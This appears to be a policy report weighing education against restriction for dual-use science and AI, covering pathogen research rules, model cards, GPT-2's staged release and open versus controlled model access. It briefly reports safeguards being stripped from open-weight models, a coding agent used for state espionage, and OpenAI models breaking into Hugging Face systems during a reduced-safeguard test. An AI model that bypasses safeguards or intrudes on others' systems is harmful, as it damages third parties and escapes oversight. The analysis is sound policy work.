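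Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, dislikes the policy's wording and thinks it could prove either too lax or too strict. Part of the problem is a footnote with instructions to weigh the medical benefits of research that the main text prohibits. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk banning research that helps to prevent illness. Better training would reduce accidents but would do little to prevent harm from the publication of dangerous results.

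Scientists have discussed building "mirror" microbes from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. None exist yet, but in theory they could threaten every living thing. Some scientists consider a ban on building them premature. In terms of Collingridge's dilemma, however, a ban would be easiest to impose now, because no industry or patient depends on mirror microbes.

Earlier review procedures found surprisingly few experiments to stop. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) observes that the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research after 2001, yet people kept citing the same few worrying experiments. Either dangerous experiments are rare, or the scientists who review research often fail to recognise them.

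The 2026 policy relies heavily on researchers to recognise the work it covers. Lead researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals meet the definitions. If any work unexpectedly meets them, they must halt and report it within 24 hours. They can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise such work. Institutions must therefore train their researchers every year, so the restriction relies on education to work.

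### Asilomar, codes of conduct and courses

Biologists tried to govern themselves long before these rules. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

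Asilomar is often cited as an example of responsible science, but it didn't rely on responsibility alone. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned its advice into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. The field was also small, and its leaders knew one another. Researchers later relaxed the precautions as experience suggested that most of the work was safe. The organisers concentrated on accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting offers little evidence about deliberate misuse. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk research.

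Two codes of conduct ask scientists to consider how others might misuse their work and to teach their students to do the same. Chemists from more than 20 countries wrote the Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015 with the OPCW's support, and the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines followed for biologists in 2021. Neither code carries penalties, but an employer or a professional society can adopt the principles as binding rules.

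Since 2000, the OPCW's Associate Programme has also trained chemists and engineers, mainly from developing countries, in the treaty's requirements and in safe industrial practice. An advisory board on education and outreach, which first met in 2016, helps the organisation reach schools, universities and the public. These programmes help people who want to comply but may not know how. They do not stop people who intend harm, such as the chemists in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

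### What scientists know, and what teaching changes

Many life scientists know little about how research in their field could be misused. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) cites studies from eight countries, including the United States, Kenya and Ukraine, in which practising scientists showed little awareness of dual-use threats or of the Biological Weapons Convention. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018), Swiss scientists who handled dangerous pathogens discussed misuse regularly, but participants judged awareness low in most other fields. Graduate students said their courses had covered scientific integrity and laboratory safety but not misuse.

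Journal editors were not much better prepared. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) describes a survey of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and one editor apparently thought such a policy would mean using two methods of peer review.

Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025, *Unmet Expectations*) analysed 127 responses to their early 2022 survey of researchers at a leading American university who alter DNA or RNA in living things. They asked how often a typical scientist should consider a given risk and how often the respondents considered it themselves. Each respondent in the comparison answered about one of three risks.

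| Risk | Had formal training on it | Faculty who met their own standard | Other researchers who met theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 70% | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse of laboratory materials | 13% | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Release of information that others could misuse | 7% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

Most respondents fell short of the standard they set for their colleagues, and they did worst on misuse of materials. Training doesn't obviously explain this pattern, because respondents did about as well on information release, which few had studied, as on accidents, which most had studied. The groups are too small to show whether training made a difference, and people may have set an easier standard for some risks than for others.

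Between 71% and 93% of respondents, depending on the risk, agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it, so indifference isn't the explanation either. But only seven respondents thought that career pressures encouraged anyone to consider these risks. A course can't fix that if promotion depends on publishing quickly. For this reason, Williams-Jones argues that institutions and funders are also responsible, since they shape how researchers work and what they gain from it.

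Respondents found risky information more burdensome to deal with when they were writing up a study than when they were designing it, rating the burden at 3.29 and 2.39 respectively on a five-point scale. By the time they write up a study, they have spent the money and need to publish. Greene and colleagues suggest short checklists that researchers could use to clear most projects quickly and identify the few that need closer attention. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office has published one such checklist.

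There is much less evidence on whether teaching changes what scientists do. Greene and colleagues relied on respondents' own accounts and did not test a course. They cite a 2020 randomised trial by Dena Plemmons and colleagues of more general ethics training, which brought discussions of authorship and data management into laboratories at two American universities. More than four months later, laboratory members reported better conversations about ethics, but the trial measured their perceptions and was not about dual-use research. None of these studies measured whether scientists who had taken a dual-use course later redesigned, reported or abandoned a risky experiment.

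### A drug-discovery model in reverse

An experiment published in 2022 showed how easily specialists can overlook potential misuse. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, designed possible drugs with a machine-learning model that normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the company changed the model to favor toxic molecules instead. Within six hours the model had generated about 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons, though the researchers made none of the molecules.

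In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) admit that the company's scientists had never thought about this possibility in decades of drug design. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the result a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs.

Urbina and colleagues recommended both education and restriction. They wanted universities to strengthen ethics training for science students and extend it to computing students, and companies to adopt a code of conduct based on the Hague guidelines. They also proposed structured access, in which people use a model through a service its developer controls, and a hotline for reporting suspected misuse to the authorities. They drew partly on practices in machine learning, where some conferences had begun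 asking authors to discuss the effects of their work.

Critics thought the paper exaggerated the danger. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called it an "unreasonable spectre", since the world already has more than enough chemical weapons. The chemist Derek Lowe doubted that anyone bent on harm would need a new one. The model only predicted toxicity, and its predictions could be wrong. An attacker would still have to obtain ingredients, make the substance without dying and find a way to deliver it, which takes skills and materials that a list of molecules doesn't supply.

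This objection is strong against the claim that 40,000 designs amount to 40,000 weapons, but weaker against the recommendations, most of which cost little. Urbina and colleagues were also less confident that the practical barriers would hold, and worried about weak oversight of companies that make chemicals to order. If those barriers provide most of the protection, governments have good reason to maintain them. The general purpose criterion would make any of the new molecules illegal as a weapon, even one that appeared on no list, but officials can enforce the criterion only once someone begins to acquire or make something.

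The July 2026 policy on pathogen research also treats design and production differently. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern takes part. Funding restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to create the agent. This approach assumes that making an agent will stay much harder than designing one, and Mehta and Hopkins count automated laboratories among the developments adding to the risk.

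## Machine-learning research: documentation, ethics teaching and publication norms

People who prefer education to bans often cite the history of machine learning, which has produced biased, invasive and deceptive systems. Amazon, for example, trained an experimental program to score job applicants on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The program discriminated against women, and Amazon abandoned it. Governments left machine learning legal, and researchers tried to reduce such harms mainly by giving people more information. They documented models and data, discussed possible harms in their papers, and taught ethics to computing students. Some also tried restraint, most famously when OpenAI delayed the release of a language model in 2019.

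### Labels for models and data

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a datasheet for every dataset, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. It records why and how the data were collected, what they contain and which uses suit them. In a 2019 paper, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, a similar document for a trained model. They wanted each card to cover the model's training, intended uses and limitations, and to break down test results by characteristics such as sex and age, because a good average can hide frequent errors for one group. An employer considering a program like Amazon's could then see how well it worked for women.

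Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, encourages developers to write model cards. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
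|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation (test results) | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model, which helps other developers, but they seldom described where it fails, which a careless user most needs to know. Only about one in 13 of the models on the site had a card with a section on limitations, and the share of cards with such a section was falling. When developers gave test results, they tended to report a single average, which can hide the differences between groups that Mitchell and colleagues wanted to expose.

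Automatic model-building tools apparently generated about 85% of the few sections on environmental impact. Changing these tools may therefore improve documentation more than urging thousands of developers to write it.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study, examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found a similar imbalance. More than 90% covered the model's design, test measures and computing needs, and roughly 60% listed uses for which the model was unsuitable. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, or how far people can understand why a model produces its outputs. The two studies chose and scored cards differently, so these figures don't show that cards improved after 2022.

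The largest developers have become less open by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores them out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the 2025 edition also used different questions and included new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Scores can vary this much because disclosure is voluntary.

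Better cards might still change what users do. To test this, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison group. Average weekly downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group.

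The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Even a reliable increase in downloads would be weak evidence about safety, because a card that warned people away from an unsuitable model would reduce its downloads. Developers who learn that cards attract users have a reason to write cards but not to describe a model's faults in detail.

### Impact statements

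In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, went further and required every accepted paper to include a statement of its possible consequences for society, both good and bad.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable", which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for application papers. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to the language model the company held back in 2019.

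Broader impact statements tended to emphasise benefits. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as those of "limitation". Counting words is a crude test, but a closer reading of 300 statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) also found that some omitted negative consequences entirely. Others named a field that the research might affect but did not explain how. A few were much more useful, including one that worked through the effects of a method on parole decisions.

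The conference gave authors little reason to try harder. It told them it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, though it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which respondents saw the statement as a "burden", although most had spent less than two hours on it. Respondents also wanted examples to follow.

In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which included a question on whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they covered the subject.

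The experiment was a limited test of the idea, because it lasted one year and came with little guidance. Ashurst and colleagues think it made some authors reflect on ethical problems. Neither analysis measured whether anyone changed a project as a result. By the time a paper is finished, it is late to change the project, as the survey of life scientists also suggested.

### Ethics courses and codes

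Ethics teaching reaches future developers before they have a product to defend, but what they learn depends on the course. Casey Fiesler and colleagues examined 115 technology ethics syllabi in 2020 and found that their content varied widely. Liang and colleagues propose adding model documentation, a practical skill that teachers could assess, to the AI curriculum.

Some evaluations suggest that ethics teaching affects students' attitudes. At the University of Toronto, Diane Horton and colleagues added short ethics modules to computing courses and reported in 2022 that students became more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with it. Students with these attitudes may still build whatever an employer asks for.

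Evidence on a much lighter form of education, reading a code of ethics, is less encouraging. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). These participants' decisions did not differ detectably from the others'. The result is mainly evidence against expecting much from a document that people read once, rather than against ethics courses.

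Developers can also ignore such codes without losing the right to work. The Gradient's *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part I/II)*, a 2021 essay by the programmer Christopher Moran, points out that a lawyer who lies to a court can be disbarred, while software developers generally don't need a licence or have to join a professional association. Moran suggests requiring licences for developers of machine-learning services that governments buy.

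Moran also argues that responsible development costs more. For example, a face-recognition model that works equally well across sexes and races is more expensive to build than one that works well only on white men. If buyers don't demand the better model, an engineer who has learned to build it may never get the budget, a problem also seen in the Uber case.

A few researchers have made sacrifices to act on their doubts. Joseph Redmon, the original author of YOLO, a widely used system for recognising objects in images, left the field because he disliked how others funded and used his research. Other researchers continued to develop YOLO.

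### Licences that forbid listed uses

Developers can share a model on the condition that it isn't used for purposes they disapprove of. Responsible AI Licences, first proposed in 2018, let people download and adapt a model if they agree to avoid listed uses, such as harassment or deliberate disinformation. These licences don't meet the standard definition of open-source software, which rules out restrictions on what the software is used for.

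Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences at the end of 2023, including the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model BLOOM. The total overstates how many developers chose these licences independently, because anyone who shares an adapted version of Stable Diffusion must pass on its restrictions.

The licences are hard to enforce because a developer has to discover a breach before suing over it, and usually can't see what happens on someone else's computer. They may work on established companies, whose lawyers read the terms and whose products are visible, but a fraudster who already risks prison has little reason to fear a copyright claim.

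A developer who runs a model as a service has more control. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its face-recognition service, Rekognition, for a year. Moran counts this ability to withdraw access as an advantage of proprietary software, though it also makes customers dependent on the company's judgement.

### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could often continue for several coherent paragraphs. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

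OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks. It did not propose restricting the underlying research, which it thought nobody could control without slowing AI as a whole. It also said the public would need to become more sceptical of online text, so it expected education to be part of the response.

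The company then released larger versions in stages. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a standard agreement for sharing models |
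| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI first gave the sizes of the two smaller GPT-2 models as 117 million and 345 million parameters. Before the final release, which Synced (2019) reported the same day, OpenAI gave selected researchers access to the larger models. Teams at four institutions studied whether the model's text persuaded people, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had, and how easily software could detect its output.

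### Objections to the delay

Many academics who worked on language software disliked the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that they considered the model technically unremarkable and the secrecy a bid for publicity. Howard, who had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models, thought the technical complaint missed the point because GPT-2, though mostly a larger version of an earlier model, showed the public what such a system could do.

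Howard was more worried about who would get the model. The previous version had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times as large. Renting 80 processors for a month would cost around $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 after trial and error. A foreign government could easily pay that for an election campaign, while many small organisations that might help defend against it could not. But a sudden release would have given nobody time to prepare. Howard concluded that he did not know which choice was right.

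Others compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had made fake pictures possible without destroying society. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Ease of use matters for the same reason when comparing Grok with older photo editors.

Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted the danger but argued that it made openness more important, because defenders needed the same tools. His reversal doesn't refute the second argument, but it suggests that some researchers were more attached to openness than to any particular reason for it.

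### What the delay achieved

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face and a team that included researchers at the University of Washington had also adopted staged releases. Later that month two master's students at Brown University published their version of the full model to show that withholding the original was pointless. They had trained it with about $50,000 of free cloud computing. OpenAI therefore kept a model of that size from the public for about six months, longer than the couple of months that Howard had considered the minimum.

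Research during those months gave some reasons for concern. In one test, 72% of a group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had first selected suitable samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Size seemed to matter less among the largest versions. People rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest model's 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

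Detection worked less well than a detection rate of about 95% suggests. If 10,000 posts in a million were machine-written, a program that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of human posts would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so more than four in five flagged posts would be human. OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It thought its own detector would have to be combined with human judgement, information about the source of a text, and public education.

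OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It mainly monitored online communities, where a careful propagandist would be unlikely to announce a campaign.

Only days earlier, in a harmless demonstration, the Harvard student Max Weiss had used GPT-2 to send 1,001 artificial comments on a proposal for Idaho's health programme. He used the smallest version of the model, which OpenAI had released in February. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* reports that these made up 55.3% of all comments on the proposal. Weiss later asked 108 people to tell a sample of them from human comments, and they were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. He described himself as "a very novice coder" in Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments*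 (2020).

Holding back the larger models could not have prevented this. Fake comments also predate language models. In 2017 a US regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, and 96% were part of campaigns that sent near-identical comments, many made by swapping synonyms in a template. GPT-2 made such comments harder to recognise because it wrote each one afresh.

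The staged release gave researchers time to study GPT-2, but nobody knows whether it prevented any harm. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed improving the method by having a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly because researchers might hesitate to publish unflattering results if the developer could end their access. A staged release fails if the model leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered the model as an online service.

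### When publication helps attackers

Participants in the dispute over GPT-2 borrowed heavily from computer security, where researchers commonly publish the flaws they find after giving the manufacturer time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this practice makes sense for software flaws but may not for AI research.

They first consider what attackers gain from publication. It most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to produce it. It makes little difference to those who could have discovered the result themselves or who can't use it. Different parts of a publication also help different people. For instance, a government could have trained its own GPT-2 from the paper, while Weiss needed a finished model and somebody else's code.

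Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new and they can find a solution and put it into use cheaply. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, since a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Discoveries in other fields may not meet them. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key for a building from one ordinary key and its lock. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, so locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Publishing methods of uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs and would not have helped anyone survive a nuclear attack.

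Shevlane and Dafoe think AI often resembles the locks more than the software, because its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. They exploited the way people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no software update can change. Detection may help, but it could require monitoring private calls. Attackers can also use a published detector to select the fakes it misses, as the makers of Grover, a model designed to write fake news, found in their tests.

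Supporters of publication reply that attackers will obtain the knowledge anyway. That may be true of governments, but many other attackers have less money and expertise. Defenders may also need publication less than its supporters suppose, since companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers who could make the same discoveries. Shevlane and Dafoe respond to the claim that another team will soon publish the same result by suggesting that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

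They conclude tentatively that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their framework covers only security and leaves out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, so a result that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing.

Weiss's experiment shows that some social systems are easy to repair. The tests the federal government added to its comment portal fit the framework, because one organisation controlled the website and could make the change for everyone. How people judge a voice on the telephone is harder to change, because no single organisation controls it.

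### "Forbidden knowledge"

Thilo Hagendorff, a German AI ethicist, wants machine-learning researchers to go further and treat some results as "forbidden knowledge", too dangerous to produce or share freely. The idea comes from nuclear physics, biology and computer security. Hagendorff would judge a result by how much harm it could do, how soon, and how much skill someone would need to misuse it.

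One of Hagendorff's examples is a 2018 study in which Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang trained software to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Kosinski and Wang warned that the method threatened the privacy and safety of gay people, but argued that withholding the study would have denied people the chance to take precautions and legislators the chance to protect them. The argument about legislators is better, because they can ban such software, while a gay person in a hostile country can do little about photographs that are already public.

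Researchers can publish only part of their work. They can describe a result in general terms, publish an outline of the algorithm, release some of the code, or provide a finished model with instructions. The creators of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, published only an outline, to avoid harming online poker. Hagendorff also proposes giving approved people structured access to risky models and having journal editors consider delaying some papers.

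But journals control only part of the field. Authors can post papers online without review, and companies can release products without writing a paper. In one survey, most researchers opposed letting editors reject work over its social acceptability. Secrecy also makes results harder to check, and a company can use it to attract attention, as critics accused OpenAI of doing. Hagendorff acknowledges these problems and suggests a state agency to oversee dangerous results.

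Hagendorff disputes the idea that restraint is futile because someone else will do the work. He argues that it is not certain anyone else will, and that ethical behaviour can spread by example. The groups that copied OpenAI's staged release partly support his argument, but the Brown students are evidence that such an example has little influence on people who think it mistaken.

Even Hagendorff would not restrict basic machine-learning research, because it has too many legitimate uses. He would restrict only particular applications and would also educate people about the risks. He presents the two measures as complementary, and expects preparing society to be useful however well the restrictions work.

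### How much of this was education

Education was never the only safeguard against harmful uses of machine learning, because existing laws applied to what people did with it. American employers could not legally discriminate against women, whether a manager or a program made the choice. This law probably gave Amazon a stronger reason to abandon its hiring software than any ethics course could have.

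Governments also added restrictions as new products appeared. The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, limits the collection of personal data, including for training models. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle claims that it had broken an Illinois law by collecting data about people's faces without consent. Several American cities, including Boston and Minneapolis, restricted government use of face recognition. None of these measures made it illegal to study or teach machine learning.

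Voluntary restraint was easier to get around. Google dropped Project Maven, a US military programme to recognise objects in war zones, after protests by its researchers. Another company, Anduril, soon took up the work. Only the government could have decided whether the military got the software.

This history is good evidence against banning a general method. Machine learning has a very wide range of uses, and anyone with an ordinary computer and a textbook could get started on most of them. A ban would have stopped its use in medical research as well as in fake news, and would have been very hard to enforce. But the benefits came from leaving the method legal, and there is little evidence that model cards, impact statements or ethics courses did much to reduce the harm.

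The precedent is therefore much weaker when someone uses it to defend a particular product. A country can let students learn how image generators work and still prohibit an app that turns photographs of people into fake nudes, just as the chemical weapons treaty bans chlorine as a weapon but allows its use for cleaning water.

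## Powerful AI models: open release or controlled access

A country can ban an app that makes fake nudes with little harm to anyone else because the app does only one thing, but a general-purpose AI model can do thousands. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes the Chinese company's newest model for building games, researching investments and writing software. A model that is good at writing software can also find flaws in it and write programs that exploit them. Banning the model would end all of these uses, so the dispute is mostly about whether anyone should be able to download a powerful model or only use it through a service that its developer controls.

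### What publishing the weights gives away

A developer releases a model openly by publishing its weights. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) calls a model fully open-source only if the developer also releases the code and training data, but the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

Model weights are easy to copy. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes and would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, though running the model takes far more expensive equipment. Forkast notes that people can post copies elsewhere and run the model on computers with no internet connection. Moonshot could not recall Kimi K3 if the model proved dangerous, and the company can't see what people do with their copies.

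Safeguards are much weaker in a downloaded model, because whoever holds the weights controls the whole system. Anderljung and Hazell write that disabling the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion took trivial effort. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) estimate that stripping the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

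Companies, researchers and, reportedly, attackers all use openly released models. Airbnb's customer-support assistant runs on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Researchers use open weights to study how models work inside, which they can't do through a chat window. In September and October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, and the House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

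### Access through a service

Under structured access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Customers open accounts, send requests over the internet, and receive the model's answers. The developer can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Anderljung and Hazell also suggest checking customers against lists of known scammers and people under government sanctions. A developer could also store the model's outputs so that police with a warrant could trace a text to whoever generated it, though this would threaten everyone else's privacy.

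Computer security is especially hard for filters, because someone repairing a program and someone attacking it can ask for exactly the same thing.

One solution is to look at the customer as well as the request, as DNA suppliers do. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's general models block most security work, but approved security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access. Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026) lists the levels as Defense, Red Team and Specialized, and says applicants must show who they are and what work they do.

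These controls can fail. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Controlled access still let Anthropic detect the campaign. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no developer would have been monitoring how it was used.

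Controlled access doesn't reliably keep a model's capabilities from competitors either. The House committees say federal investigators caught Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce the models' capabilities. Controlled access also does nothing about a developer's own mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test with reduced safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who turned down the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They think regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how organisations run and contain their models.

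### Marginal risk

A model that can explain how to pick a lock adds little danger if every library has a book on the subject. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

Their method has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and how. The analyst then estimates how much of this harm already happens without open models, and how well existing defences cope with it. The last three steps are to look for evidence of what harm open models add, assess how easily society could defend against that added harm, and state the assumptions behind the answer.

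Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological attacks, and found that most studies left out some of these steps. For example, a study might show that a chatbot gives out worrying facts about viruses without checking whether a search engine does too. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made that comparison in an experiment published in January 2024. Some teams planned an imaginary biological attack using a chatbot and the internet, and others used the internet alone. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

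The method does not always favour openness. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. But they thought open image generators had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because the generators made them much easier to produce and victims had few defences. These conclusions, like RAND's, apply to the models of their time, and the one about software flaws now looks wrong.

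Critics object that small increases in risk add up. If each new model enables 10% more people to carry out some attack, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases about 2.6 times as many people can do it. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so one developer's careless release makes other developers' models look harmless.

This objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on who is deciding. A company cannot undo its rivals' releases by withholding its own model, so it can reasonably ask what that model would add. A government that sets rules for all developers should consider the combined effect of their releases.

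### The 2024 decision to monitor

The US government adopted the idea of marginal risk in 2024. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. That July, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, decide which signs would indicate that the risks had grown, and be ready to act, if necessary by limiting access to some models.

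This was a sensible response to weak evidence, but it depended on the government still being able to restrict a model when a warning came. If an agency detects a danger after a developer has published the model's weights, it is too late to restrict that model. The agency may also have no authority over the developer.

Both problems arose with Kimi K3. On 23 July 2026, days before Moonshot published the weights, the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States released a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. One test simulated an attack on a company network that takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, had averaged step 11, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading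 American models averaged step 28.5, and the best of them completed the attack six or seven times in ten.

The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, so the scores exaggerate what an ordinary customer could get from them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block the attacks. A criminal may therefore have found the weaker model more useful. The institutes had identified the risk in time, but Moonshot is a Chinese company and went ahead with the release.

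### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026, and this time the company itself tried to limit misuse. Before the open release, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. For comparison, it also trained a version that kept this material. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

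| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. This is probably because writing an exploit depends mostly on general programming skill, which Moonshot was not going to remove from a model it sells to programmers. The released version solved 65.7% of the tasks in a test of coding agents, almost as many as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

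Filtering training data may work better for knowledge that ordinary users rarely need. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small language models. The models did much worse on questions about such weapons and no worse on other subjects, and the effect lasted through extensive attempts to retrain them. Data filtering is one of the few safeguards suited to open weights, because it is harder to undo than a filter added after training.

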